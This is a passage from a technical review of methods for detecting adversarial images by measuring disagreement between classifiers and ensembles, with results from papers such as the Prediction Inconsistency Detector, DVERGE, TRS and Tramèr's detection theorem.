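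loss = max(0, α + *d*(anchor, same class) − *d*(anchor, different class))

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero when the image of the other class is farther from the anchor than the image of the same class by at least α. The network learns only which images belong close together, so it has no label scores of its own. To obtain some, Adam and colleagues compared each new image with 50 random training images of every class and applied softmax to the average similarities.

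The disagreement score is the absolute difference between the two models' confidence in LeNet's label, and the detector raises an alarm at 0.4. Under the simplest attack on LeNet, 1,060 altered images also fooled the triplet network, but only 70 of them escaped the detector. On the others, the triplet network was wrong in a different way from LeNet. Two ordinary classifiers agreed much more often in the test by Waseda and colleagues, giving the same wrong label to 63% of the images that fooled both. However, the attacks and images in the two tests were not comparable.

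The drawback was that the auxiliary model, a triplet network, was weak. LeNet misread about 1% of ordinary digits, but the two models disagreed on 9% of them, and the detector flagged a similar share. Adam and colleagues did not consider false positives a major concern at that rate, but an operator would have to send almost one in ten ordinary digits for review to protect a classifier that is about 99% accurate.

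The same study supports the link between gradient similarity and transfer. Adam and colleagues inserted noise-removing components at different points in LeNet and computed attacks on the version with all of them. Across the other versions, the correlation between gradient similarity and the success of those attacks was at least 0.99. These were all variants of one small network, so the correlation may be weaker between unrelated models. Adam and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to have orthogonal gradients, an idea that later work on diverse ensembles developed much further.

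### The Prediction Inconsistency Detector

A detector can also work without any scores from the primary model. The Prediction Inconsistency Detector, proposed by Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, needs only the primary model's label *y* and the auxiliary model's confidence in that label, *g*(*y*). Its disagreement score is

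*I* = 1 − *g*(*y*)

In the stop-sign example from the background section, the auxiliary model gives "stop" a confidence of 0.85 on the clean sign, so the score is 0.15. On the manipulated sign, the primary model outputs "speed limit" and the auxiliary model gives that label a confidence of only 0.18, so the score is 0.82. This works even if the auxiliary model misclassifies the sign, as long as it gives the primary model's label low confidence.

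Han and colleagues compared this score with three others that also use the primary model's confidence. The first subtracts the auxiliary model's confidence in *y* from the primary model's, as Adam and colleagues did, but keeps the sign. The second sums the absolute differences over all labels, which gives twice the score *D* from the background section. The third sums them over only the primary model's top three labels, so it would equal the second in this three-label example.

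The choice matters most when the primary model has gone through adversarial training, which makes classifiers less confident. The made-up figures below show why.

| Image and primary model | Primary model (stop / yield / speed limit) | Auxiliary model (stop / yield / speed limit) | 1 − *g*(*y*) | Difference for *y* | Sum over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary model | 0.92 / 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
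| Attacked, ordinary model | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Clean, less confident model | 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Attacked, less confident model | 0.40 / 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With the less confident model, the sum over all labels is 0.60 for both images, so it can't distinguish them. The simplest score doesn't change because it ignores the primary model's confidence.

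The measured results follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG19 network as the primary model, the average AUCs over ten attack settings were:

| Disagreement score | Ordinary VGG19 | Adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − *g*(*y*) | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| Difference for *y* | 98.58% | 96.74% |
| Sum over the top three labels | 98.75% | 77.76% |
| Sum over all labels | 98.96% | 78.94% |

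Han and colleagues therefore adopted the simplest score. It also suits a primary model that runs as a closed service and returns only a label.

A second set of tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ResNet50 as the primary model. The average AUC was 98.31% for the ordinary version of ResNet50 and 96.81% for the adversarially trained one. Some of the ten attack settings used the primary model's weights, some only queried it, and one was a transfer attack computed on a related network. The transfer attack gave the lowest AUC in three of the four experiments, with a minimum of 92.23%. An attack designed to work on unseen models is more likely to affect the auxiliary model too.

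Comparing two models also detected manipulated images better than feature squeezing, which compares one model's outputs before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an average AUC of 82.36% with the ordinary VGG19 and 63.80% with the adversarially trained one.

### Which second classifier to add

The auxiliary model in these tests was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. To see which auxiliary models would help detect an attack, Han and colleagues took attacked images that the ordinary VGG19 mislabeled as "airplane" and measured four other models' confidence in that label. Confidence was low for the vision transformer, an adversarially trained ResNet34 and CLIP (a model trained on images and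 text), but high for an ordinary ResNet34 because the attack often fooled it too. When the attack targeted the adversarially trained VGG19 instead, all four models had low confidence in the false label.

They then measured the average AUC for the three promising types of auxiliary model, replacing ResNet34 with a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-S, on ImageNet.

| Auxiliary model | CIFAR-10, ordinary primary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained primary | ImageNet, ordinary primary | ImageNet, adversarially trained primary |
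|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| CLIP | 98.36% | 98.37% | 95.34% | 94.28% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional network | 95.14% | 92.75% | 96.93% | 95.06% |

Han and colleagues attribute the vision transformer's lead to its different architecture and its high accuracy on ordinary images. They cite Mahmood and colleagues (2021), who found that attacks computed on convolutional networks often fail to fool vision transformers. But the tests can't separate the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer classified 98.35% of ordinary images correctly and the adversarially trained ResNet34 only 83.44%, so the transformer's lead over the ResNet34 may owe as much to accuracy as to architecture. Different training data was not essential, since the vision transformer and the ResNet50 were both trained on ImageNet.

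Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Having Second Thoughts?*, tested more combinations. They used five convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and let each of the six check every other model as well as itself. After the first classifier labels an image, two other models search the image for an object matching that label. The second classifier then labels a crop of the region they find. The detector rejects the first answer if the second differs, and a failure to find any matching region also counts as a detection. Averaging their results under a strong attack on the first classifier gives:

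| Pair | Average detection rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A convolutional network checking itself | 39% | 22% to 51% |
| Two different convolutional networks | 77% | 71% to 85% |
| A convolutional network and the vision transformer | 89% | 83% to 92% |
| The vision transformer checking itself | 88% | One result |

Using any second convolutional network worked far better than reusing the first, and a pair that included the vision transformer worked better still. But the vision transformer did almost as well when paired with itself, so the difference in architecture can't fully explain the improvement. The cropping and the search for a matching object also contribute, and their effects might differ for another attack.

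Neither study shows that a vision transformer will always expose an attack on a convolutional network. Attacks computed on a slightly robust convolutional network can transfer to transformers, even when they target a specific label, as described in the theory section. Dissimilar models are also not always better, since a study of driving perception found that similar models made the best pairs.

### Ordinary mistakes and false alarms

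Han and colleagues attacked only images that the primary model had classified correctly, and they appear to have drawn their ordinary images from the same set. This leaves out ordinary images that the primary model gets wrong, which are a common cause of false alarms.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG19 misclassified 7.8% of test images and the vision transformer misclassified 1.65%. Even if the vision transformer repeated the VGG19's mistake every time it was wrong, their labels would conflict on 6.1% of unmanipulated images. The adversarially trained VGG19 misclassified 25.8%, so its labels would conflict with the vision transformer's on at least 24.2%. The disagreement score is at least 0.5 whenever the labels conflict.

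Some of these alarms would still be useful, since the primary model is wrong in most of them. But an operator looking for attacks would count them all as false positives and would have to raise the threshold. The figures also suggest that an operator with enough compute to run the vision transformer on every image might do better to make it the primary model and use the VGG19 as the check.

Lee and Vijayan included images that the first classifier got wrong. In their simplest version, one classifier labelled the object again with the background blanked out. The two labels differed on 20% to 36% of ordinary images, depending on the classifier and image set. Keeping some background around the object let the detector accept more correct answers. Still, a detection rate of 77% or 89% is much less impressive if the same detector rejects a fifth of ordinary images.

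### Vision-language models as a second view

CLIP, the other transformer in the tests by Han and colleagues, is a vision-language model trained to match images with text rather than to predict labels from a fixed list. It classifies a photograph by measuring how well the image matches a short phrase for each label, so an operator can use it as an auxiliary model without training it on the primary model's task. Its lower accuracy on ordinary images reduced its AUC by a few points, but on average it still beat every single-model detector in the comparison.

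A detector can also use more of a vision-language model's output than its top label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly an image matched 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They summarised the pattern of matches in 43 numbers, including how much it changed when they slightly shifted or blurred the image or adjusted its contrast. A small neural network then used these numbers to classify the image as attacked or clean. The idea is that an attack that changes the label from "ship" to "frog" may also disturb how strongly the image matches phrases the attacker didn't consider.

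The small network was trained on one type of attack and tested on four others, across three image collections and three vision-language models. The AUC ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%. Checking only the model's confidence in its top label was far less reliable, with AUCs from 58.27% to 99.98%. In one test, the full method had an AUC of 98.70%, close to the Prediction Inconsistency Detector's result on ImageNet, and caught 92.85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the confidence check, because the model had to process three altered copies as well as the original.

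The attacks in this study targeted the same vision-language model that the detector reads, so the detector examines one model in a second way rather than comparing two. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test whether a detector using the same 43 numbers would detect attacks on a separate classifier. Such an attack might barely affect the vision-language model, leaving the detector little to find. Comparing the two models' labels would then be the more natural check.

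### Attackers who target both models

Monteiro and colleagues computed each attack on only one of their two classifiers, so they did not test an attacker who knows both. Han and colleagues tested an attacker who had full access to both models and tried to make them output the same false label, and compared the result with a standard attack on the primary model alone.

| Images and primary model | AUC, attack on the primary model only | AUC, attack on both models |
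|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 96.17% | 86.00% |

Detection became little better than guessing with the ordinary VGG19. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A standard attack limited to one-eighth of that fooled the ordinary VGG19 on 38% of images, so on those images the attacker could use most of the allowed change to mislead the vision transformer as well. This fits the linear example, in which fooling a second model took a push at most 41% larger.

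The standard attack fooled the adversarially trained VGG19 only 45% of the time, even with the full 8/255. The better AUC therefore seems to come mainly from a primary model that is harder to fool. That model classified only 74.2% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the ordinarily trained version. Han and colleagues tried only one method of attacking both models and did not report how often it fooled both. A stronger attack might lower these figures further.

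Adam and colleagues tested an attacker who targeted both the triplet-network detector and the classifier, a version of LeNet with noise-removing components. The strongest attack fooled the classifier on about 70% of images, while the detector's accuracy fell to about 64%. They subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that less than 7% of the attacks beat both defences. But if the detector missed 36% of the altered images, 7% is roughly the smallest share that could have beaten both. The share could be as high as 36% if every image the detector missed also fooled the classifier.

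Another of their experiments shows that an attack's success depends heavily on which system the attacker studies. They made LeNet harder to predict by switching its noise-removing components on and off at random. An attack computed on the unprotected network fooled this changing version 14% of the time, while one computed on the changing version itself succeeded 98% of the time, because it could adjust to each arrangement in turn.

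Detectors that use only one model also lose much of their accuracy when the attacker tries to evade them. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had AUCs of about 99% to 100% against three attacks that didn't target it. Against versions of those attacks that did, it scored between 76.9% and 82.4% with a closely related model. Four simpler detectors that look for images with unusual embeddings averaged between 65.6% and 69.3% in the same test.

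Another option is to train auxiliary models to imitate another network on clean images only, so that they should agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on unusual ones. In a master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) trained several student networks to reproduce the internal features of a pretrained ResNet-18 and used the gap between the students and the ResNet-18 as the disagreement score. On two of the four image collections, this was the only detector tested that still worked when the attacker knew the detector and targeted it too. Every detector failed on the other two.

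## Image ensembles trained to disagree

An operator can train a group of classifiers to fail differently, rather than search for ones that already do, by adding a term to the training loss that penalises some kind of similarity between them. Most researchers who have tried this measured resistance, meaning how often the group's averaged answer stayed correct under attack, but the earliest method below was built to detect manipulated inputs.

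### Penalising agreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to be accurate on ordinary images and to disagree on slightly noisy ones. Let *pₙ*(*k*, *x*) be member *n*'s confidence in label *k* for image *x*, and let *x̃* be the same image with random noise added. The loss is

loss = average over members of [−ln *pₙ*(*y*, *x*)] + λ × average over pairs of [Σₖ *pₙ*(*k*, *x̃*) *pₘ*(*k*, *x̃*)]

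The first part is the usual loss for the correct label *y*. The second measures agreement by multiplying two members' confidence scores for each label and adding the products. If both members give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to the same three labels, their agreement is 0.82. If one member gives the 0.90 to a different label, their agreement drops to 0.09. The weight λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy.

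The noise is usually too faint to change the correct label, so this loss penalises members even when they agree on that label. Bagnall and colleagues accept this because they want the members to react differently to anything outside the training data.

The detector compares rankings instead of confidence scores. Each member gives rank 0 to its most likely label, 1 to the next, and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each label, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. Here is the calculation for three members and three labels, with made-up rankings of a stop sign:

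| Input | Member A's ranking | Member B's ranking | Member C's ranking | Totals (stop / yield / speed limit) | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | stop, yield, speed limit | stop, speed limit, yield | stop, yield, speed limit | 0 / 4 / 5 | 0 |
| Attack fools A only | speed limit, stop, yield | stop, yield, speed limit | stop, speed limit, yield | 1 / 5 / 3 | 1 |
| Attack scatters the answers | speed limit, stop, yield | yield, speed limit, stop | stop, yield, speed limit | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 |
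| Shared wrong answer | speed limit, yield, stop | speed limit, stop, yield | speed limit, stop, yield | 4 / 5 / 0 | 0 |

A score of 3 is the highest possible here. Bagnall and colleagues flagged images scoring above 2 for handwritten digits and above 5 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Both datasets have ten labels. The higher threshold is lenient because five members could each choose a different label and the detector would still accept the image if they all ranked the same label second.

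On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged 4.6% of ordinary images. The table gives the results for an attacker with full access to the five networks. The last column is calculated from the reported detection rates and the accuracy on accepted images.

| Attack | Detected | Misclassified and not detected |
|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Many small steps | 48.8% | 50% |
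| Smallest change that works (DeepFool) | 42.6% | 35% |
| Search for a confident wrong answer (Carlini and Wagner) | 68.1% | 30% |
| Many small steps, also aimed at making members agree | 27.1% | 49% |

When the attack also aimed for agreement among the ensemble's models, the detection rate fell by nearly half. This did not help the attacker overall, because the ensemble classified more of the accepted images correctly. That result probably reflects how the attack balanced its two aims more than the strength of the detector. In another test, an attacker unaware of the detector made a larger change to the images to get a very confident wrong answer. The ensemble classified 9.6% of the images correctly and the detector flagged 7.0%, so at least 83% were both misclassified and accepted. Bagnall and colleagues considered the change very large.

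Training on noise also made the detector sensitive to noise. It flagged 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless random noise and 30.4% of noisy digits, compared with 0.9% of clean digits. Noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, because a random change to a small photograph almost always points in a direction far from the gradient. Members trained to disagree on random changes may therefore still agree on the changes an attacker would choose.

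### ADP: different second choices

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which aims to make an ensemble's members differ without interfering with the right answer. It leaves each member's top label alone and trains the members to spread their remaining confidence over different wrong labels.

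For each member, take the confidence scores for the wrong labels and scale the list to length 1. Put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix *U*. The ensemble diversity is the determinant

*ED* = det(*U*ᵀ*U*)

which is 1 when the lists are all orthogonal and 0 when any two are identical. For two members it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. Suppose the right answer is "stop" and one member gives "yield" 0.08 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the other gives 0.02 and 0.08. The cosine is 0.47 and the diversity 0.78.

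Training then minimises

loss = sum of the members' usual losses − α*H* − β log(*ED*)

where *H* is the entropy of the averaged scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. If α is zero, the best solution is for every member to put all its confidence in the correct label, which leaves no second choices to diversify. With both terms, ten labels and three members, the best solution gives each member its own three wrong labels. The division can change from one image to the next.

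Networks are trained to disagree in the hope that an attack towards a wrong label that one member rates as likely will fail against the others. Pang and colleagues reported that three small networks trained this way had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers with full access to them, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained in the ordinary way. These attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01 of the brightness range. Pang and colleagues also used the diversity as a disagreement score, and reported that it helped filter out larger attacks that fooled the ensemble nearly every time.

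But ADP controls only the scores on training images. Two members can rank the wrong labels differently on an ordinary photograph and still have their scores move the same way when an attacker changes it.

### GAL: different gradients

The gradient describes how a member responds to a change, so it is a more direct target. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a gradient alignment loss (GAL):

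*GAL* = log Σ exp(gradient similarity of members *a* and *b*), summed over all pairs

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the ensemble to lower a smooth substitute for the highest gradient similarity between any two members, because the highest similarity itself is harder to lower by ordinary training. They also added noise to the training images so that the gradients would differ around each image and not just at it. Common networks have many gradient values of exactly zero, which blocks the training signal, so the researchers replaced the component that produces the zeros.

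They tested only transfer attacks, computed on a separate group of five networks with the same architecture and training data. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most successful attack rose from 8.6% to 50.0% when the attack could change pixels by up to 0.03, and from 3.2% to 11.7% when it could change them by up to 0.09. They suggested that the same loss could train a detector if applied to images unlike the training data, but left that for later work.

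GAL keeps falling when the similarity goes below zero, so for two members it is lowest when their gradients are exactly opposite. *TRS* objects that such models contradict each other instead of being diverse. In a real network, the gradients may be opposite only near the original image, so a detector may not get the protection of the linear example, where no push can fool two models with opposite gradients.

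### DVERGE: different weaknesses

A different group from the one behind TRS, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each member on the weaknesses of the others. Suppose the training data include a frog *x* and a ship *xₛ*. The method looks for a slightly altered ship *z* that produces nearly the same signals as the frog inside member *i*:

*x′ᵢ* = the *z* that minimises ‖*hᵢ*(*z*) − *hᵢ*(*x*)‖², with no pixel of *z* more than ε from *xₛ*

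Here *hᵢ* is the output of one of the network's internal layers, chosen at random for each pass through the data. The resulting image still looks like a ship to a person, but member *i* tends to classify it as a frog. The other members then train to label it "ship". Each member takes a turn as member *i*, so each learns to ignore the brittle patterns the others rely on.

Ordinary adversarial training makes a network resist attacks on itself, which pushes it to stop relying on brittle patterns altogether. A network in a DVERGE ensemble can keep using some brittle patterns, as long as they differ from the ones the other networks use, so it loses less accuracy.

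In groups of three models, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, between 60% and 70% of attacks on one ADP member also fooled another. For one pair of GAL members, more than 80% of attacks on the first also fooled the second. Only 3% to 6% of attacks transferred between DVERGE members.

Transfer rates did not always stay that low in bigger groups. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained five members with larger altered images, most pairs became more diverse, but in one pair, 79% of attacks on the first member fooled the second, and 48% of attacks on the second fooled the first. They had no explanation for this. An operator who compared only those two networks would have a poor detector, even though the group as a whole was diverse.

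### TRS: different gradients and smoother models

The training method in *TRS* pursues both of the properties that its bounds call for, low gradient similarity and smoothness. For each pair of members F and G, it adds

λ₁ × |gradient similarity| + λ₂ × max over *x̂* of (‖∇*L*(*x̂*, *y*)‖ + ‖∇*M*(*x̂*, *y*)‖)

where *L* and *M* are the members' losses. The absolute value makes orthogonal gradients the ideal, not opposite ones. The second part searches the neighbourhood of each training image for the point *x̂* where the losses are steepest and reduces the steepness there.

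A version that reduced steepness only at the training images, without searching the neighbourhood around them, scored 15.7% on CIFAR-10 under a strong repeated attack with pixel changes of up to 0.01. This was less than a third of the full method's score. Smoothness contributed slightly more than low similarity did, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to diversity alone, since a model with a less steep loss is harder to fool even on its own.

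Later methods mostly combine these ideas. *LOTOS* (2024) applies orthogonality to the networks' layers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews other approaches that train against attacks on a range of public models, or that save time by using weaker attacks and encouraging diversity in the networks' internal representations.

### Transfer attacks and direct attacks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues retrained ADP and GAL to compare them with DVERGE under the same conditions. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. A direct attack is computed on the ensemble itself, with full access to its weights. The numbers in the headings are the largest change to any pixel, as a fraction of the brightness range.

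| Training | Ordinary images | Transfer from ordinary networks, 0.03 | Transfer from networks trained the same way, 0.03 | Direct attack, 0.01 | Direct attack, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | Not tested | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | Not tested | 69.1% | 48.2% |
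| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | Not tested | 71.4% | 44.1% |

In the transfer tests, the researchers attacked each image in 30 ways and counted it as correct only if the group classified all 30 versions correctly.

DVERGE resisted half the transfer attacks of size 0.03 but almost none of the direct attacks of the same size. Transfer attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker trained substitute models with DVERGE, which requires knowing the method but not the weights. Adversarial training resisted direct attacks far better but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 17 percentage points. Combining it with DVERGE recovered some of that accuracy and slightly improved resistance to transfer attacks, but made the ensemble more vulnerable to the larger direct attack.

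Adding members helped DVERGE. With eight members, its accuracy was 65.0% under transfer attacks from ordinary networks at 0.03 and 10.7% under direct attacks. GAL did worse with eight members than with three against the same transfer attacks (21.7%), but better against small direct attacks.

Tests of direct attacks in *TRS* give nearly the same CIFAR-10 results for the older methods at 0.01:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | MNIST digits, 0.10 | MNIST digits, 0.15 |
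|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 28.8% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% | 93.0% | 85.1% |

TRS was also the most accurate method under large transfer attacks. With pixel changes of up to 0.06 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 25%, while every other method in the comparison was below 6%. With small changes, its accuracy was about the same as DVERGE's.

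TRS's lead depends on the attack. Against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, DVERGE scored 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and TRS scored 44.2%, perhaps because DVERGE protects mainly against changes in the gradient direction, while TRS smooths the loss in all directions. An attack that limits the total change instead of the change to each pixel cut TRS's accuracy on the digits to 1.4%.

None of these tests used disagreement between ensemble members to detect attacks. An attacker who only has to make the average wrong may leave one member confidently right, and comparing the members would then expose the attack. But an attacker who knew about this check would also try to make the members agree. The low scores under direct attack therefore don't show how well a detector built on these ensembles would work, but they give little reason for confidence.

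### What stronger attacks did to the claims

The same kind of ADP ensemble scored 48.4% in its original test and 9.3% when Yang, Zhang and colleagues retrained and attacked it. Pang and colleagues used ten attack steps in the original test, and the later test used fifty steps and several starting points. *TRS* reports 9.0% for ADP, so the low figure does not seem to come from a mistake in retraining.

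The retrained version showed another warning sign. With eight members and pixel changes of up to 0.02, ADP's accuracy was 4.9% under direct attack but only 0.4% under transfer attack. An attacker with full access can do anything a transfer attacker can, so direct attacks should never do worse. When they do, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads the attack towards the inputs that fool the model. Those inputs still exist, and an attack computed on another model can find them. Anyone evaluating an ensemble can easily check for this problem by comparing the two accuracies.

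In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, including ADP, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated and has to be tailored to each defence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite this re-evaluation as evidence that ensembles trained like ADP remain highly vulnerable.

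The same thing happened in 2024 with a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It had seemed more credible than most because attacks on it produced changes that looked meaningful to people, which suggested that the attacks were following useful gradients and that the defence relied on the sort of patterns robust models use. It had also passed a respected standard test with high but plausible results. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in the original evaluation and concluded that the defence is not highly robust against worst-case changes.

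Other ensembles have done no better. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles based on transforming the input were less robust under adaptive attack than their designers expected. *CARE* (2024) reviews the field and reports that it is still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust at all.

The evidence for DVERGE is somewhat stronger than it was for ADP. Raising the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the original attack had not stopped too early. A different attack might still lower it further.

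### A robust detector is also a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting manipulated inputs is not much easier than classifying them when the attacker is fully informed, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Call a detector robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it accepts *x* with the correct label and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives it the correct label. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image *x̂*, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the classifier works as follows:

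1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search must succeed, because the original image *x* lies within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of *x̂*, so it is at most ε from *x*. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label is correct even if the search finds an image other than *x*.

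Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111 or the reverse. The receiver can also correct one flipped bit by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived.

No one could run this classifier in practice. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can change by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255 in either direction, the classifier has to search up to 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹. A more efficient search would have to solve an optimisation problem that is intractable for neural networks in general.

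The result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust with more computation. A detector that implies such a classifier should therefore be as surprising as the classifier itself. For example, a detector robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, without additional data, reached about 79%.

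Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. This too is impractical in general, and it lowers accuracy because the detector also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust. If computing time is ignored, detection can therefore withstand attacks at most twice as large as classification can.

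The theorem applies to claims that a detection rate will hold whatever the attacker does, not to claims of a high rate against an attacker unaware of the detector.

A claim can pass the check and still be false. In tests by Bagnall and colleagues, half the images attacked in many small steps, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, were misclassified and accepted, so the detector was robust on at most half. A classifier with 50% accuracy under changes of up to 0.015 would be unremarkable, since the adversarially trained group of three in the DVERGE tests scored 59.2% at 0.02. The claims for ADP and Ensemble Everything Everywhere weren't extravagant either, and only better attacks showed they were wrong.

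### What forced diversity costs on ordinary images

Ensemble members that disagree more under attack may also disagree more when there is no attack. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), by Abe and colleagues, warns more generally that forcing ensemble members to disagree can harm the ensemble's accuracy.

The methods above differ widely in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, GAL lowered the accuracy of a group of five ResNet-20 networks from 88.9% to 84.0%. A group containing several network designs lost less, falling from 89.7% to 88.2%, and its accuracy under the most successful transfer attack at a perturbation size of 0.03 still rose from 10.6% to 42.4%. With DVERGE, an operator can adjust the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to transfer attacks. Training three members with altered images that differed by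 up to 0.07 instead of 0.03 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4% and raised accuracy under transfer attack from 4.2% to 53.2%.

ADP is the strongest evidence for the other side, because it slightly improved the ensemble's accuracy. The error rate of the averaged prediction fell from 6.78% to 6.56% on CIFAR-10, and from 30.35% to 29.80% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the individual members' average error rate rose from 8.5% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 39.6% on CIFAR-100.

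That is a small gain for a system that averages its members' answers, but a loss for one that raises an alarm when they conflict. As with a pair of classifiers, a member and the group must disagree on ordinary images at a rate at least equal to the difference between their error rates. ADP raised that minimum from 1.7% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 9.8% on CIFAR-100.

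## Driving perception: comparing object detection with segmentation

A self-driving car often already runs several vision models on the same camera image, so comparing their outputs to detect attacks adds little computation. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, tested this in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* by pairing a model that draws boxes around objects with one that outlines them. Pairs of similar models detected attacks best, even though attacks transferred easily between them.

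### Matching boxes with outlines

An object detection model outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "rider". An instance segmentation model outputs a labeled outline of each object. On an ordinary image, the two outputs should mostly agree.

Chen and colleagues count a box and an outline as a match if they are in the same place and have the same label. To compare places, they put a box around the outline and divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result has to exceed a set limit, such as 50%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares:

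*C* = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* = matches/boxes and *b* = matches/outlines

Suppose the detection model draws 8 boxes, the segmentation model draws 4 outlines, and 3 of them match. Then *a* is 0.375, *b* is 0.75 and *C* is 0.5. The formula simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes and outlines, here 6/12. *C* is 1 when every object has a match and 0 when none does. The system raises an alarm when *C* falls below a threshold, so 1 − *C* is the disagreement score.

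### Thirty pairs of models

The test used six detection models and five segmentation models, all fine-tuned on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Each model has a backbone, which extracts patterns from the image, and a head, which turns those patterns into boxes or outlines. Eight of the backbones were convolutional networks, either ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101, and the other three were vision transformers.

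Chen and colleagues attacked each model separately on 1,000 images, in 40 small steps along that model's gradient. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, and any wrong output counted as a success.

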